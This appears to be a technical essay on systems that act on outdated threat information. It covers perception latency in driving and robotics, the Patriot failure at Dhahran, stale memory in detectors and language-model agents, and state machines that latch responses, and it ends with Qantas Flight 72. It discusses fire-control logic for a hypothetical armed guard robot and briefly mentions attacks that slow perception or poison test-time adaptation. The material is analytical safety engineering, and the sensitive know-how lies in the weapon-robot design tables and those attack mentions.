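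Waiting for a fixed cycle also adds delay. An earlier design of the Sony Honda computer combined its sensor results every 100 ms, so a result that just missed one round could wait up to 100 ms for the next. The software then stamped the combined data with the time of the merge, which made old data look recent to every later program. Saito and colleagues changed the design so that the camera's exposure time stays with the data through to the planner, and results from slower sensors are projected forward to that time by assuming constant velocity. Without the original time, later programs cannot calculate how old their information is, and the countdown to a threat report's expiry would start too late.

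### Scoring detectors against the present

Researchers usually test a detector by giving it an image, waiting for its output and comparing that output with the same image, so the delay doesn't affect the score. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) proposed a benchmark that counts the delay. It plays street video at 30 frames per second and, at every frame, compares the detector's latest finished output with where the objects are at that moment. A detector that needs 700 ms per image is therefore always at least 21 frames behind.

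The scores fell sharply. Li and colleagues used average precision, a standard score from 0 to 100 for how completely and exactly a detector finds the objects in an image. An accurate but slow detector that took 700 ms scored 38.0 in the ordinary test and 6.2 in theirs. A detector that took only 31 ms, less than the time between two frames, did no better. It scored 6.0 because it worked on heavily shrunken images and missed almost all of the smaller objects. The best compromise took 57 ms and scored 12.0.

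Li and colleagues then raised the score to 13.0 by sometimes making the detector wait for a newer frame. Suppose the 57 ms detector finishes an image at 57 ms. The newest frame dates from 33 ms, and the next is due at 67 ms. If the detector starts immediately on the 33 ms frame, it delivers a result at 113 ms, when that frame is 80 ms old. If it waits 10 ms for the next frame, it delivers a result at 123 ms, when that frame is only 57 ms old.

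Forecasting helped more. A Kalman filter that predicted each detected object's current position raised the score to 16.7, and to 17.8 with a slower, more accurate detector. In a simulation with unlimited graphics processors, the score reached 20.3, little more than half of the original 38.0.

These averages don't show that forecasting increases the error when a threat ends, even though it reduces the error on average. For example, if a pedestrian turns back towards the kerb, a detector without forecasting reports where she was a moment ago, while one that extends her old course reports her further out in the road.

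Later work made the test easier to pass by using detectors that finish processing each frame before the next one arrives. *StreamYOLO* (2022) explains that a slow detector's result for frame 1 may be scored against frame 3, while a detector that keeps up with the video skips no frames and has a smaller, regular lag. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends the test to three-dimensional positions estimated from cameras and checks predictions at several moments instead of once per frame.

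Many driving models have become slower. Huang and colleagues timed conventional driving models at 63 to 85 ms per plan, but models built on language or video models took 0.49 to 4.1 seconds, on a newer graphics card than Li and colleagues used in 2020. These newer models also had higher benchmark scores. The slowest took almost six times as long as the detector whose score fell from 38.0 to 6.2, although the comparison is loose because these models output driving plans instead of a list of objects.

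### Acting several times on one observation

Robots that run on large models have a similar problem, because the model is too slow to choose every movement separately. Many of them use *action chunking*, in which the model produces a sequence of actions, called a chunk, from one observation. The robot carries out part of the chunk before the model produces another, so the later actions are based on older information than the first ones.

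*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) defines inference delay as the number of complete control steps that pass while the model computes a chunk of actions. Huang and colleagues measured inference times from 27.5 ms for a small robot model, Octo-small, to 385 ms for a larger one, π0. On a robot arm that carries out 50 actions per second, Octo-small would have a delay of one step and π0 a delay of 19.

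The simplest method is to stop after each chunk and compute the next. According to *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026), the robot then stands idle or repeats its last action during every computation. The alternative is to compute the next chunk in the background while the robot continues with the current one. With a delay of 19 steps, the model has to start at step 6 for the robot to switch at step 25. A robot that switches chunks every 25 steps acts on observations that are 0.38 to 0.88 seconds old, and 0.63 seconds on average, which is again d + T/2. If the arm is swerving around a person's hand and the person withdraws it just after the model has taken its observation, the arm may keep avoiding the empty space for 0.88 seconds. These figures don't include the camera's own delay, which *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) leaves out of its definition of inference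 delay for simplicity.

By the time the new chunk is ready, the robot has carried out 19 more actions from the old one. Methods that revise a chunk midway have to treat these actions as fixed, and *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) calls this part of the chunk "non-modifiable". The longer the model takes, the more actions are fixed and the later any correction can start. *FutureRTC* (2026) attributes the jumps between consecutive chunks to the gap between the moment the model prepares for and the moment the robot acts. The delay also varies between computations, depending on the network, the graphics processor and the command queue, so the controller has to use an estimate of the delay to plan when to switch chunks.

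These methods prevent pauses, but a robot that never pauses can still be slow to react. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* defines real-time execution as requiring only that the next action is always available, whatever the model's inference frequency. An arm could meet that definition while moving to avoid a hand that is no longer there.

Huang and colleagues tested SimLingo, a leading driving model, in a simulation where the car repeated its last command whenever a plan took longer than 500 ms. The car collided on 80 to 90 percent of the routes. In a separate test, they froze the camera image in random bursts of up to one or three seconds but gave the model the car's current speed and position, and collisions stayed close to their normal rate. *Beyond Planning* (2026) reports a similar contrast at a latency of 0.1 seconds. When perception ran only five times per second,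 a controller that held its last command failed badly, while one that kept adjusting the command between perception results was hardly affected.

An old command is dangerous because it no longer fits the car's movement. For example, the car keeps turning after it has turned far enough. Fresh speed and position readings correct this, but they don't show whether a pedestrian has left the road. The frozen images did little harm on average, perhaps because few of the random bursts happened when something important changed. So I would not take these results as evidence that a system can safely respond to threats using old images.

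The contrast was much weaker on the real vehicle. With DriveVA in control at 5.4 km/h, the safety driver had to take over three times in 6.1 minutes when the car followed the latest plan using its current position, and four times in 7.4 minutes when it held the last command. The two rates are nearly the same, and seven interventions are too few to show a difference between the methods.

### When the delay grows

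A latency budget reflects the conditions under which it was measured. Huang and colleagues ran five models on a vehicle's computer and on the same type of graphics processor in the laboratory, and the inference times of three models differed by more than 10 percent. Under the vehicle's standard load, three of the five exceeded the deadline. Even recording data for later analysis can take enough computing power to disturb the driving software, according to *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025).

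The delay also depends on the scene. Saito and colleagues expect processing to take longer when there are more objects and lanes to handle. Security researchers have shown that an attacker can exploit this kind of dependence by crafting inputs that slow perception software down with extra work. Such an attack can do harm without hiding or inventing a threat, because it makes every estimate older, including the estimate that a threat has ended.

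Huang and colleagues tested how extra delay affects a car by deliberately holding back its plans, with no attacker involved. A fast model, LTF, drove the car along a 143-metre route at up to 4 metres per second. With an extra 0.5 or 1.0 seconds of delay, the car completed all six trips. With an extra 2.0 seconds, the safety driver had to take over on both trips. The median age of the plans was then 3.88 seconds, during which a car at 4 metres per second travels 15.5 metres. At 20 metres per second, a car covers that distance in less than 0.8 seconds, so tolerance of delay at low speed is weak evidence of tolerance at higher speeds. The route also mainly tested whether the car could stay in its lane and make a turn, which is easier with an old plan than reacting to a person.

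### The wrong clock at Dhahran

A system can also look for a threat at the wrong moment because its clock is wrong. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. It also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot air defence missile battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire. The US General Accounting Office investigated for Congress, and its report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains why.

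When the Patriot's radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the software used the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. It then processed only the echoes from that area, called the range gate, and treated an object inside it as a confirmed Scud. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software converted the count into seconds with 24-bit arithmetic. One tenth can't be written exactly in binary, so the conversion lost about a ten-millionth of a second per count.

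The error grew while the system stayed on. After eight hours it was 0.0275 seconds, which shifted the range gate by 55 metres, or 20 percent. After about 20 hours the shift reached 137 metres, or 50 percent, and the Patriot could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its error was about 0.34 seconds and its range gate was off by 687 metres. The radar searched the wrong place, so the software never confirmed the missile.

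The Army knew about part of the problem. On 11 February, the Patriot project office received data from Israeli forces showing the 20 percent shift, and on 16 February it released corrected software. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times", but did not specify a limit, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to make it fail. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The corrected software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

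At Dhahran, the system failed to act against a real Scud, so this was not a case of a stale threat estimate. It is still sometimes useful as a warning about time, because every check on the age of information, including information about threats that have ended, depends on a clock. If the clock that stamps a report and the clock that checks it disagree by a third of a second, the system may accept an expired report or reject one that is still valid. Neither error will show up in a test that lasts only an hour.

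## How learned models and AI agents hold on to outdated information

A system that runs on a learned model can act on old information even when fresh readings reach it without delay. The old information may be in a running memory of earlier inputs or in the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and normally stay fixed during use. For example, a driving detector with a stale running memory may still report a cyclist two seconds after she has turned off the road, though new images can correct it within a few frames. A security filter with stale weights may block a website that is now safe because it was dangerous when engineers collected the training data. The filter will keep blocking the site until someone retrains or overrides it.

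### Memory inside a detector

The trackers described earlier link a detector's finished outputs. Many recent driving detectors also have a memory inside the network. They represent each possible object by an *object query*, a list of numbers that the network compares with the camera images to determine whether an object is there, what it is and how it is moving.

*ExQuery* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a detector carries predictions from one frame to the next. After each frame, the detector stores its most confident predictions, including each one's position, size, orientation, velocity and class scores, and the query's internal features. When the next frame arrives, it corrects the stored positions and directions for the car's own movement, encodes them as new queries and blends in the stored features. It also adds fresh queries for objects that may have just appeared.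 The network then compares all the queries with the new images, and the detector stores the most confident results for the following frame.

Part of this memory gets less weight when the detector's confidence is low. If its confidence in an object was 30 percent, the class information in the new query is 30 percent old prediction and 70 percent neutral filler. No fixed rule reduces the weight of the stored features in this way, because the network learns how to blend them.

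Detectors differ in which stored information they update. The detector in *Bridging Perspectives* (2025) moves each stored box at its last estimated velocity but copies the features unchanged. Earlier methods often assumed that objects stood still between frames, and *DORT* (2023) found that the resulting error in distance grew in proportion to the object's speed. *CAM3DNet* (2026) keeps 1,024 queries in a queue of four groups. It adds the 256 most confident queries from each frame and uses the oldest group, so the queries it uses are four frames old. A street rarely contains 256 objects, so each group probably includes some weak predictions, and a query for an object that has left could stay in the queue despite low confidence.

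This memory helps when a lorry passes in front of a cyclist, because her query still marks where to look when she reappears. *Frame Fusion with Vehicle Motion Prediction for 3D Object Detection* (2023) shows a scene in which the laser scanner returned no points from a certain range, and past detections restored the missing vehicles. The same process also produced a few false detections.

If the cyclist has left the road, her query carries her features to a place where the images now show only tarmac. To stop tracking her, the network must have learned to rely on the images over the memory. *JDT3D* (2024), a tracker for laser scans, trains its network for this by passing on queries for objects that have left the scene, so that it learns to suppress them. The release delay depends on what the network learned from its training examples, so an engineer has to measure it and cannot read it off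 a deletion limit.

Some designs rely on memory most when the current evidence is weakest. *You Only Need Two Detectors to Achieve Multi-Modal 3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2023) combines old and new features as

(1 − s) × history + s × current

where s is the detector's confidence in the object in the current frame. At a confidence of 0.9 the mixture is 10 percent history, and at 0.2 it is 80 percent. Low confidence, like a missed detection, can mean that the object is hidden or that it has gone, and history helps only in the first case. The paper reports that this fusion reduced both missed and false detections, so memory does not have to increase false alarms overall. However, a total of false detections does not separate departed objects from other errors.

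There is little direct evidence on how long these detectors keep boxes for objects that have left. *Once Detected, Never Lost* (2023) extends tracks through gaps without a time limit and reports that the added boxes lead to many false positives, but its system labels recordings afterwards and can use later frames as well as earlier ones. In *High-temporal-resolution event-based vehicle detection and tracking* (2022), a method for recovering missed vehicles could turn a sporadic false detection into a continuous one, but in that case the object never existed. The benchmark that Sun, Zhang and colleagues use, nuScenes, measures how well a system finds objects and how accurately it estimates their position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes, but it doesn't count the frames for which a box remains after its object has gone. A tester could measure this by erasing a vehicle from a recording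 and counting the frames until its box disappears.

### When the world moves away from the training data

*Distribution shift* means that the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in its training data, as when a self-driving car trained in California drives through snow. *Concept drift* is a change over time in the relation between the inputs and the thing to be predicted, a definition that *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) takes from Gama and colleagues. If x is the input and y the correct label, distribution shift changes P(x) and concept drift changes P(y | x). Many writers use "concept drift" for both. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) applies it to any change in the statistical properties of data over time, whether abrupt, gradual or recurring.

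Malware classifiers, which sort programs into harmful and harmless or into families of harmful ones, are a standard example because attackers keep changing their programs. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out that detecting drift from the error rate requires correct labels immediately, and in malware detection they usually arrive much later. Careless tests can also hide drift. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization* cites TESSERACT, a study showing that bias in how researchers divide data over time inflates the reported accuracy of Android malware classifiers.

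Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, looked for drift without using labels. They divided malware samples into batches by date and had a program sort each batch into clusters of similar samples. They then calculated the silhouette coefficient, which for one sample is

(b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Values near 1 mean that the clusters are compact and well separated. Mishra and Stamp used this score to decide when drift had probably occurred and retrained the classifier at those points. It was far more accurate than a classifier that they never retrained, and generally within 1 percent of one that they retrained on a fixed schedule, at a lower cost.

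This research is mostly about new attacks that an old model misses. The end of a threat is harder to detect from the data alone. Suppose a filter learned to block a web address that was spreading malware, and the owner has since cleaned the site. Requests to the address look exactly as they did before, so P(x) has not changed and a method that examines only the inputs cannot detect the difference. Only the correct label has changed, from harmful to harmless, and someone has to supply the new label.

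*Test-time adaptation* updates a model while it is in use, without labels. The simplest methods recalculate the averages and spreads that a network uses to rescale its internal signals, so that images taken in fog, for example, produce signals in the range the network was trained on. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes such updates as lightweight and effective against shifted inputs. These updates don't show whether a threat has ended, for the same reason that the clustering method doesn't.

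Adaptation can also teach the model something false. Some methods adjust it to make its predictions more decisive, which rewards confidence whether or not the prediction is right. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) deliberately made one such method, TENT, fail by setting its learning rate, the size of each adjustment, too high. After a few adjustments the model assigned every image to the same class. Such collapses often happen silently, and a monitor that relies on the model's own confidence may miss them because a collapsed model can be very confident. Adaptation is also open to deliberate interference. As *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) explains, it relies on incoming data, so anyone who controls part of that data can influence what the model learns.

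### Agents that act on what they read earlier

An AI agent built on a language model calls tools, for example to read a file or open a web page, and adds each result to its context, the text that the model receives at every step. The results stay there unchanged. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) calls an observation stale if it is still in the context but reading the same source again would give a different result. In the paper's example, an agent reads in a file that a shop offers free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold in the file to 50. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers no.

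An AI agent can act on information that has changed since the agent checked it. Security researchers call this a gap between time of check and time of use, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines it for language-model agents. An attacker can exploit the gap, but ordinary changes can also make the agent's information outdated. According to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a web page can change while the model is still computing its next click.

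Many older tests could not reveal whether agents hold on to outdated information because, as *Gaia2* (2026) notes, their environments changed only when the agent acted. Newer tests change something after the agent has observed it. They use files, bookings, insurance claims, business decisions and simple games, and none involves a weapon or a real threat. They are evidence of how agents treat outdated information in such tasks, but not direct evidence of how a weapon would behave.

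Liu and colleagues gave three models 40 questions to answer from a set of files. They altered a fact in the files beforehand and restored it as soon as the model had read the altered version. With unaltered files, every model answered all 40 correctly. The table shows how many they answered correctly when the files changed.

| Model | No warning | Alert that a file changed | Agent must view the change before answering | Software updates or removes the old text |
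|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

GLM 5.2 got 17 answers wrong even though the alert named the file that had changed, and nine wrong when it had to view the exact change first. Replacing or removing the old text worked better than leaving it in the context and adding a correction. The perfect scores apply to a test in which the software could detect every change to every file, but agents often read sources that give no signal when they change.

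### How often agents check again

In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) recorded whether agents rechecked the source before acting. In one task, the agent had to book a clinic appointment, and the session's location changed after the agent had read it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 cases when nothing drew attention to the change. When the confirmation page included a reminder to verify the session and a link to the record, the model succeeded in two cases and followed the link in only one. When the page also displayed the new location, the model succeeded in 15.

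The second task was to approve an insurance claim after the reimbursement limit had changed. Opus 5 requested the policy again in all ten cases and got all ten right without help. Claude Sonnet 5 requested it in one case and got one right, but it got nine right when the approval page displayed the current policy. With the same change, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from none right to five. The instructions for this task mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, while those for the clinic task did not mention a check of this kind. That difference may explain why Opus 5 always checked in this task and almost never in the clinic task. Each model handled each case only once under each condition, so the exact rates are uncertain.

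An agent that has inherited many stored facts can't check them all. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested how agents choose which ones to check. Each agent received six one-line memories about a business and could look up the source records of two. One memory was a warning not to repeat a discount that had lost customers. In half of the cases, a newer record had withdrawn the warning, but the agent could find this out only by using one of its two checks on that memory.

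Six models looked up the source of a warning in their memory in about 20 percent of episodes in the main run and 23 percent in a repeat. When Nakayashiki replaced the warning with neutral text, they looked up the same source in 67 and 73 percent. The models apparently check less often when a memory reads like a settled prohibition. When the warning was out of date, 77 percent of decisions in the main run still followed it. This share fell to 3 percent when the experimenter used one of the two checks to fetch the relevant record, so the models could use the correction once they had it.

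Of the tests, this one most closely resembles a threat that has ended, because the outdated item is a warning and the mistake is to keep obeying it. But the result is limited because the experimenter knew which record mattered, the scenario made the forbidden discount the tempting choice, and agents given four checks instead of two chose the right record in 89 percent of episodes. Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory did little to change what agents checked. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) proposes ranking an agent's stored beliefs by how much they need checking, but each check takes a step that the agent could have used for its task.

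### Outdated memory with the truth in view

Agents can make mistakes even when they have the current facts. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had language models cross a frozen lake, drawn as a grid of 64 squares, without stepping into a hole. At every step, each model received a complete description of the current grid and a memory that labelled every square safe or dangerous. Some of these labels were outdated because the squares had changed before the game began.

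When changes occurred in clusters, GPT-4o, now an old model, died in 74.4 percent of games with the outdated memory and 28.0 percent with no memory. Removing entries that the model judged out of date lowered its death rate to 31.6 percent. The unfiltered memory also raised death rates for newer models, though by fewer percentage points: from 30.0 to 49.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 1.6 to 21.6 percent for GLM-5.1, and from 8 to 12 percent for Qwen3.6.

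These deaths came from stale all-clears, the reverse of stale threats. Sun and Zhang also tested whether models could identify outdated entries from a picture of the grid. In the clustered games, Claude identified 94.5 percent of the "safe" entries for squares that had become deadly, but only 63.6 percent of the "danger" entries for squares that had become safe. Qwen identified nearly all of both. Someone crossing ice who doesn't notice that a danger has ended only takes a detour. The same error would be much more serious in a system that uses force against whatever it has marked as dangerous, though a grid game can't show how often it would occur there.

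Broader tests also find that agents often fail to revise what they have stored. *STALE* (2026) asked models about everyday facts that later evidence had overturned. The best model answered 55.2 percent of the questions correctly, and models often retrieved the new evidence without acting on it. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) found that agents gave identical assessments before and after a change in 36.3 percent of eligible episodes, and GPT-6-Luna did so in 65.6 percent. In *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the best score was 35.39 percent on 227 tasks that change midway. The paper lists acting on an outdated state as one of three recurring errors, but the tasks also require difficult replanning, so the score does not measure how often agents act on outdated information.

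Agents sometimes notice a change without being told about it. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) describes a series of file deliveries by GPT-5.5 in which a destination directory changed without notice before the seventh task. By the ninth, the agent had checked the evidence again, corrected the directory in its record and kept the five parts that were still valid. It used the corrected record for five later deliveries. This is a single illustrative case, and the agent had been told in its instructions that stored details might go stale.

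### Approvals that expire

Some designers have a second model approve or reject each action an agent proposes. An approval can go stale because the situation keeps changing while the second model works. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured this in five simulated control systems, including a sensor network and a program that assigns jobs to computers. To separate staleness from bad judgement, they replaced the approving model with a fixed rule and counted only approvals that were right when given. Eight simulator steps later, between 3.4 and 24.7 percent of these approvals were no longer valid, depending on the system.

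They then gave each approval an expiry time, roughly the distance to the safety limit divided by the recent rate of change. If a network may lose at most 10 percent of its data packets, is losing 6 percent, and has recently changed by one percentage point per step, an approval lasts four steps. At 9.5 percent it would last only half a step, so the system uses a fallback action instead. With this rule, the share of expired approvals fell to between 0 and 1.8 percent. Part of that drop may come from rejecting more actions, including some that would have stayed safe. The rule also assumes that the next few steps will resemble the last few, so a sudden change can still make an approval invalid before it expires.

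## How state machines keep a response going after its cause has ended

Most decisions in a control program don't expire on their own. The program enters a mode such as "alarm" or "emergency braking" and stays there until a rule moves it to another mode. If no rule tests whether the danger still exists, the response continues even when the sensors work, the data are fresh and the threat state is correct.

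### States, transitions and guards

Engineers often write such rules as a *state machine*, which is a list of modes, called states, and the permitted moves between them, called transitions. The machine is in one state at a time. Each transition has a *guard condition*, a test that must pass before the machine makes the move. For example, an automatic shop door has the states "open" and "closed". It moves to "open" when a sensor detects someone approaching, and back to "closed" when five seconds have passed and the doorway is empty. Without the test for an empty doorway, the door would close on anyone still in it after five seconds.

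A state machine's current state is a kind of memory, as when an automatic door's "open" state records that somebody approached. The current state also determines which inputs matter, because only the guards on transitions out of that state have any effect. A sensor can therefore report a change correctly and promptly without changing what the machine does.

Designers have several ways to keep a machine in a state. A *timer* lets the machine leave the state after a set time, whatever has happened in the meantime. A *latch* keeps a state switched on after its cause has ended, until something resets it. Many fire alarms, for example, keep ringing after the smoke has cleared, until someone presses a button. *Hysteresis* means using different thresholds for entering and leaving a state. A thermostat may switch the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so at 20 degrees the heating stays on or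 off, whichever it was before.

### A guard robot that tests only its clock

A hypothetical armed guard robot has camera software that reports ten times per second whether a person is holding a weapon. When the software detects an armed man, the robot orders him to drop the weapon within 20 seconds. The robot's state machine has three transitions.

| Current state | Guard condition | Action | Next state |
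|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Weapon in hand | Give the order, start the timer | Countdown |
| Countdown | Timer has reached 20 seconds | Open fire | Firing |
| Firing | Man is no longer upright | Cease fire | Patrol |

The man drops his weapon after five seconds. The camera software detects this and changes the threat state from "armed" to "unarmed" within a fraction of a second. But the state machine is in the countdown state, which it can leave only when the timer runs out, so the robot shoots the unarmed man fifteen seconds later. It keeps shooting until he falls, because the condition for leaving the firing state doesn't check for a weapon either.

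The robot's computer now holds two records of the same situation. The threat state is correct, so a better camera would make no difference. But the gun depends on the countdown state, which stands for "an armed man is refusing an order". That was true for five seconds and is now stale. The fault is easy to miss in testing because the robot behaves as its designers intended when a man never drops his weapon and when he never had one.

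One extra transition, from countdown back to patrol when the weapon is gone, would save this man but leave other problems. If he dropped the weapon just as the timer ran out, both guards would be true at once, and the outcome would depend on which one the program checked first. A single misread image could also cancel the countdown for a man who was still armed. A fuller correction looks like this:

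| Current state | Guard condition | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Weapon in hand in three readings in a row | Give the order, start the timer | Countdown |
| Countdown | Clear view and no weapon in hand for one second | Cancel the timer | Watch |
| Countdown | Timer has reached 20 seconds, and weapon in hand in the last three readings | Open fire | Firing |
| Countdown | Timer has reached 20 seconds, and no clear view for one second | Cancel the timer, call a human guard | Watch |
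| Firing | Any reading that does not show a weapon in hand | Cease fire | Watch |
| Watch | Weapon in hand in three readings in a row | Give a new order, restart the timer | Countdown |
| Watch | Clear view and no weapon in hand for one minute | None | Patrol |

The guard on opening fire now tests the reason for using force as well as the time, and it requires positive evidence that the man is holding the weapon. "Weapon not seen to drop" would be equivalent to "weapon in hand" only if the camera were perfect. If the man steps behind a pillar while he drops the weapon, the camera captures neither the weapon nor the drop. A robot that fired unless it had seen the weapon fall would then shoot at him when he came out. The corrected robot calls a person instead.

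The corrected robot needs three readings to start firing and only one to stop. OctoMap, by contrast, adds obstacles faster than it removes them. A robot that keeps firing after a threat has gone may kill someone, while a mapping robot loses little by driving around an obstacle that is no longer there.

The correction would let an armed man put his weapon down at 19 seconds, pick it up again and receive another 20 seconds, as often as he liked. The designer could make the timer resume where it stopped, but then a man who had complied at 19 seconds and later took out his phone would have one second to prove that it wasn't a weapon.

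### What late perception leaves unsolved

The corrected table assumes that each reading describes the present. Suppose a reading takes half a second to travel from the camera to the state machine. When the timer reaches 20 seconds, the newest reading shows the man as he was at 19.5 seconds, so he really has half a second less to comply than the 20 seconds the order gave him. If he drops the weapon just before the deadline, the robot still opens fire at 20 seconds, and the first reading without a weapon arrives half a second later. By then, a gun that fires 600 rounds per minute will have fired about five.

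The designer can fix the deadline by checking when the camera took each image. If the guard accepts only images taken at or after 20 seconds, the robot cannot fire until about 20.7 seconds, when the third such image reaches the state machine. Anyone who complies within the stated time is then safe. But a man who drops his weapon at 20.3 seconds still comes under fire, because the three images that permit the shot were taken before he dropped it. The guard moves the dangerous interval to after the deadline, and only faster perception can shorten it.

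This guard also depends on time stamps that record when the sensor data was captured. The earlier Sony Honda design stamped data with the time of merging, so old images would have passed the test as new ones. Coasting, in which the tracker fills gaps by predicting that the weapon is still in the man's hand, can cause a similar problem. If the tracker passes on its predictions in the same form as detections, three readings in a row may contain no observation. The guard on firing should therefore accept only real detections, even if the robot uses predictions to keep its camera pointed at him.

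### Why designers latch responses

Latches, timers and hysteresis all make a response outlast the evidence for it. Designers include them because evidence comes and goes, opponents deceive, and sensors briefly stop detecting.

The most common reason to keep a response going is to prevent flicker. If a system responds whenever the probability of a threat exceeds 80 percent, and the estimate wavers between 78 and 82, the response switches on and off many times a minute. Brakes that did this would jerk the car and might never slow it properly. With hysteresis, the system could start responding above 80 percent and stop only below 40, but the response would then take longer to stop after the threat ends. Suppose the threat ends when the estimate is at 95 percent, and the estimate then halves every two seconds. It falls below 80 percent after half a second but takes two and a half seconds to fall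 below 40. If the estimate settles at 50 percent, perhaps because the place is now out of the sensor's view, the response never stops, even though an estimate of 50 percent would not have started it.

A threat that seems to have ended may only be hidden. An intruder who knows that an alarm clears after ten quiet minutes can stay quiet until it does. A latch that only a person can reset prevents this, but it also locks out the legitimate user until that person arrives, which at night may take hours. A latch also defeats the purpose of threatening force, because a man who expects the robot to shoot whether or not he drops his weapon has no reason to drop it.

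Holding the last good value lets a program bridge a brief sensor loss, much as coasting does. The designer has to choose how long the hold lasts and what happens when it ends. The program can test the next reading against other evidence, or accept it only because the time is up.

The harm a latch can do depends mainly on what it keeps switched on. Many factory machines have an emergency stop button that holds the machine still until someone resets it, and stopping for ten minutes too long usually only reduces production. A gun that fires for ten seconds too long can kill people. A state that looks passive can also be dangerous. For example, a closed valve is harmless on a tank but may be dangerous on a reactor in which pressure is rising. The designer has to work out what each latched state does to its surroundings before treating it as safe.

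### When a response creates its own evidence

A response can also last too long because its effects look like the threat. Suppose a security program locks an account for 15 minutes after five failed logins, and every further failure restarts the timer. An attacker tries five passwords and gives up. The owner's phone checks for mail every ten minutes with the correct password, but the program rejects it because the account is locked and counts the rejection as another failure. The lock never ends, although the attack lasted less than a minute.

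The guard robot could make the same mistake with people. Suppose its software treats sudden movement as a sign of attack. The robot estimates a 10 percent chance that a man is an attacker and raises its gun at him, and he jerks his arm up. In data collected when nobody was threatening the people observed, 80 percent of attackers and 5 percent of harmless people moved suddenly. The robot therefore treats the movement as 16 times as likely from an attacker, and its estimate rises from 10 to 64 percent. But if 70 percent of harmless people flinch when a robot points a gun at them, the movement is only slightly more likely from an attacker, and the estimate should rise only to 11 percent.

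The update formula of Kaelbling and colleagues allows for this, because its observation term depends on what the robot has just done. The error occurs when a designer leaves out the action and uses the same figure whatever the robot has done. Collecting the right figures is harder, because someone has to observe how harmless people react to the system, including when it threatens them. A simpler precaution is to ignore reactions that the system may have caused, and to pause or back away before looking again. That is reasonable for a locked account, but it may be too slow if the man really is attacking.

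### Qantas Flight 72: a hold that ended without a check

A 2008 airliner accident shows how a sensible hold can fail at the moment it ends. The computers on an Airbus A330 monitor the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wings stall, or lose lift, so the computers push the nose down when they calculate a dangerous value. On 7 October 2008, an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas Flight 72 pitched down twice while cruising at 37,000 feet, although it was not close to stalling. The accident injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the cause to two false angle-of-attack values about 1.2 seconds apart.

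Three units supplied the angle of attack, and the computers compared their values 25 times per second. If one unit differed too much from the median of the three values for more than one second, a latch made the computers reject it for the rest of the flight. To steer the aircraft, the computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2 and limited how fast it could change. If either unit strayed too far from the median, they ignored both and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.

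If a unit failed and stayed failed, the computers rejected it after one second, before the 1.2-second hold ended. If it produced one short spike, the spike was over by the time the hold ended. Further spikes during the hold had no effect. But when the hold ended, the computers accepted one new sample without comparing it with the median or limiting the size of the change. The only check still running couldn't catch a short spike in that sample, because it required a disturbance lasting one second.

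On Flight 72, unit 1 was sending intermittent false values. Airbus reconstructed the first dive in a simulation that matched the recorded movement of the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that tilt the nose up or down:

| Time after the first spike began | Value from unit 1 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | Normal | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | False spike, shorter than one second | 2.3°, held |
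| Up to 1.2 seconds | Normal again, then a second spike of 50.6° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 seconds | Second spike still present | 26° |
| About 1.6 seconds | Normal | Falling steadily from 26° |

The held value of 2.3 degrees was about a second old but still accurate, because the aircraft was cruising steadily and its angle of attack had hardly changed. If the computers had kept using it for another half-second, the second spike would have had no effect. The fault was in the transition out of the hold, which depended only on elapsed time, as did the guard robot's decision to fire. The computers' designers had allowed for a false value that lasts and for one that disappears, but not for one that disappears and returns 1.2 seconds later. A unit that failed completely would have been safer, because the computers would have rejected it.

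The second spike continued for only about 0.4 seconds after the hold ended, but the nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds. The limit on the rate of change, which normally keeps sudden false values out, did not apply when the angle jumped to 26 degrees but did apply as it came back down. The angle therefore took more than a second to fall below the level that triggered the command. During those 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

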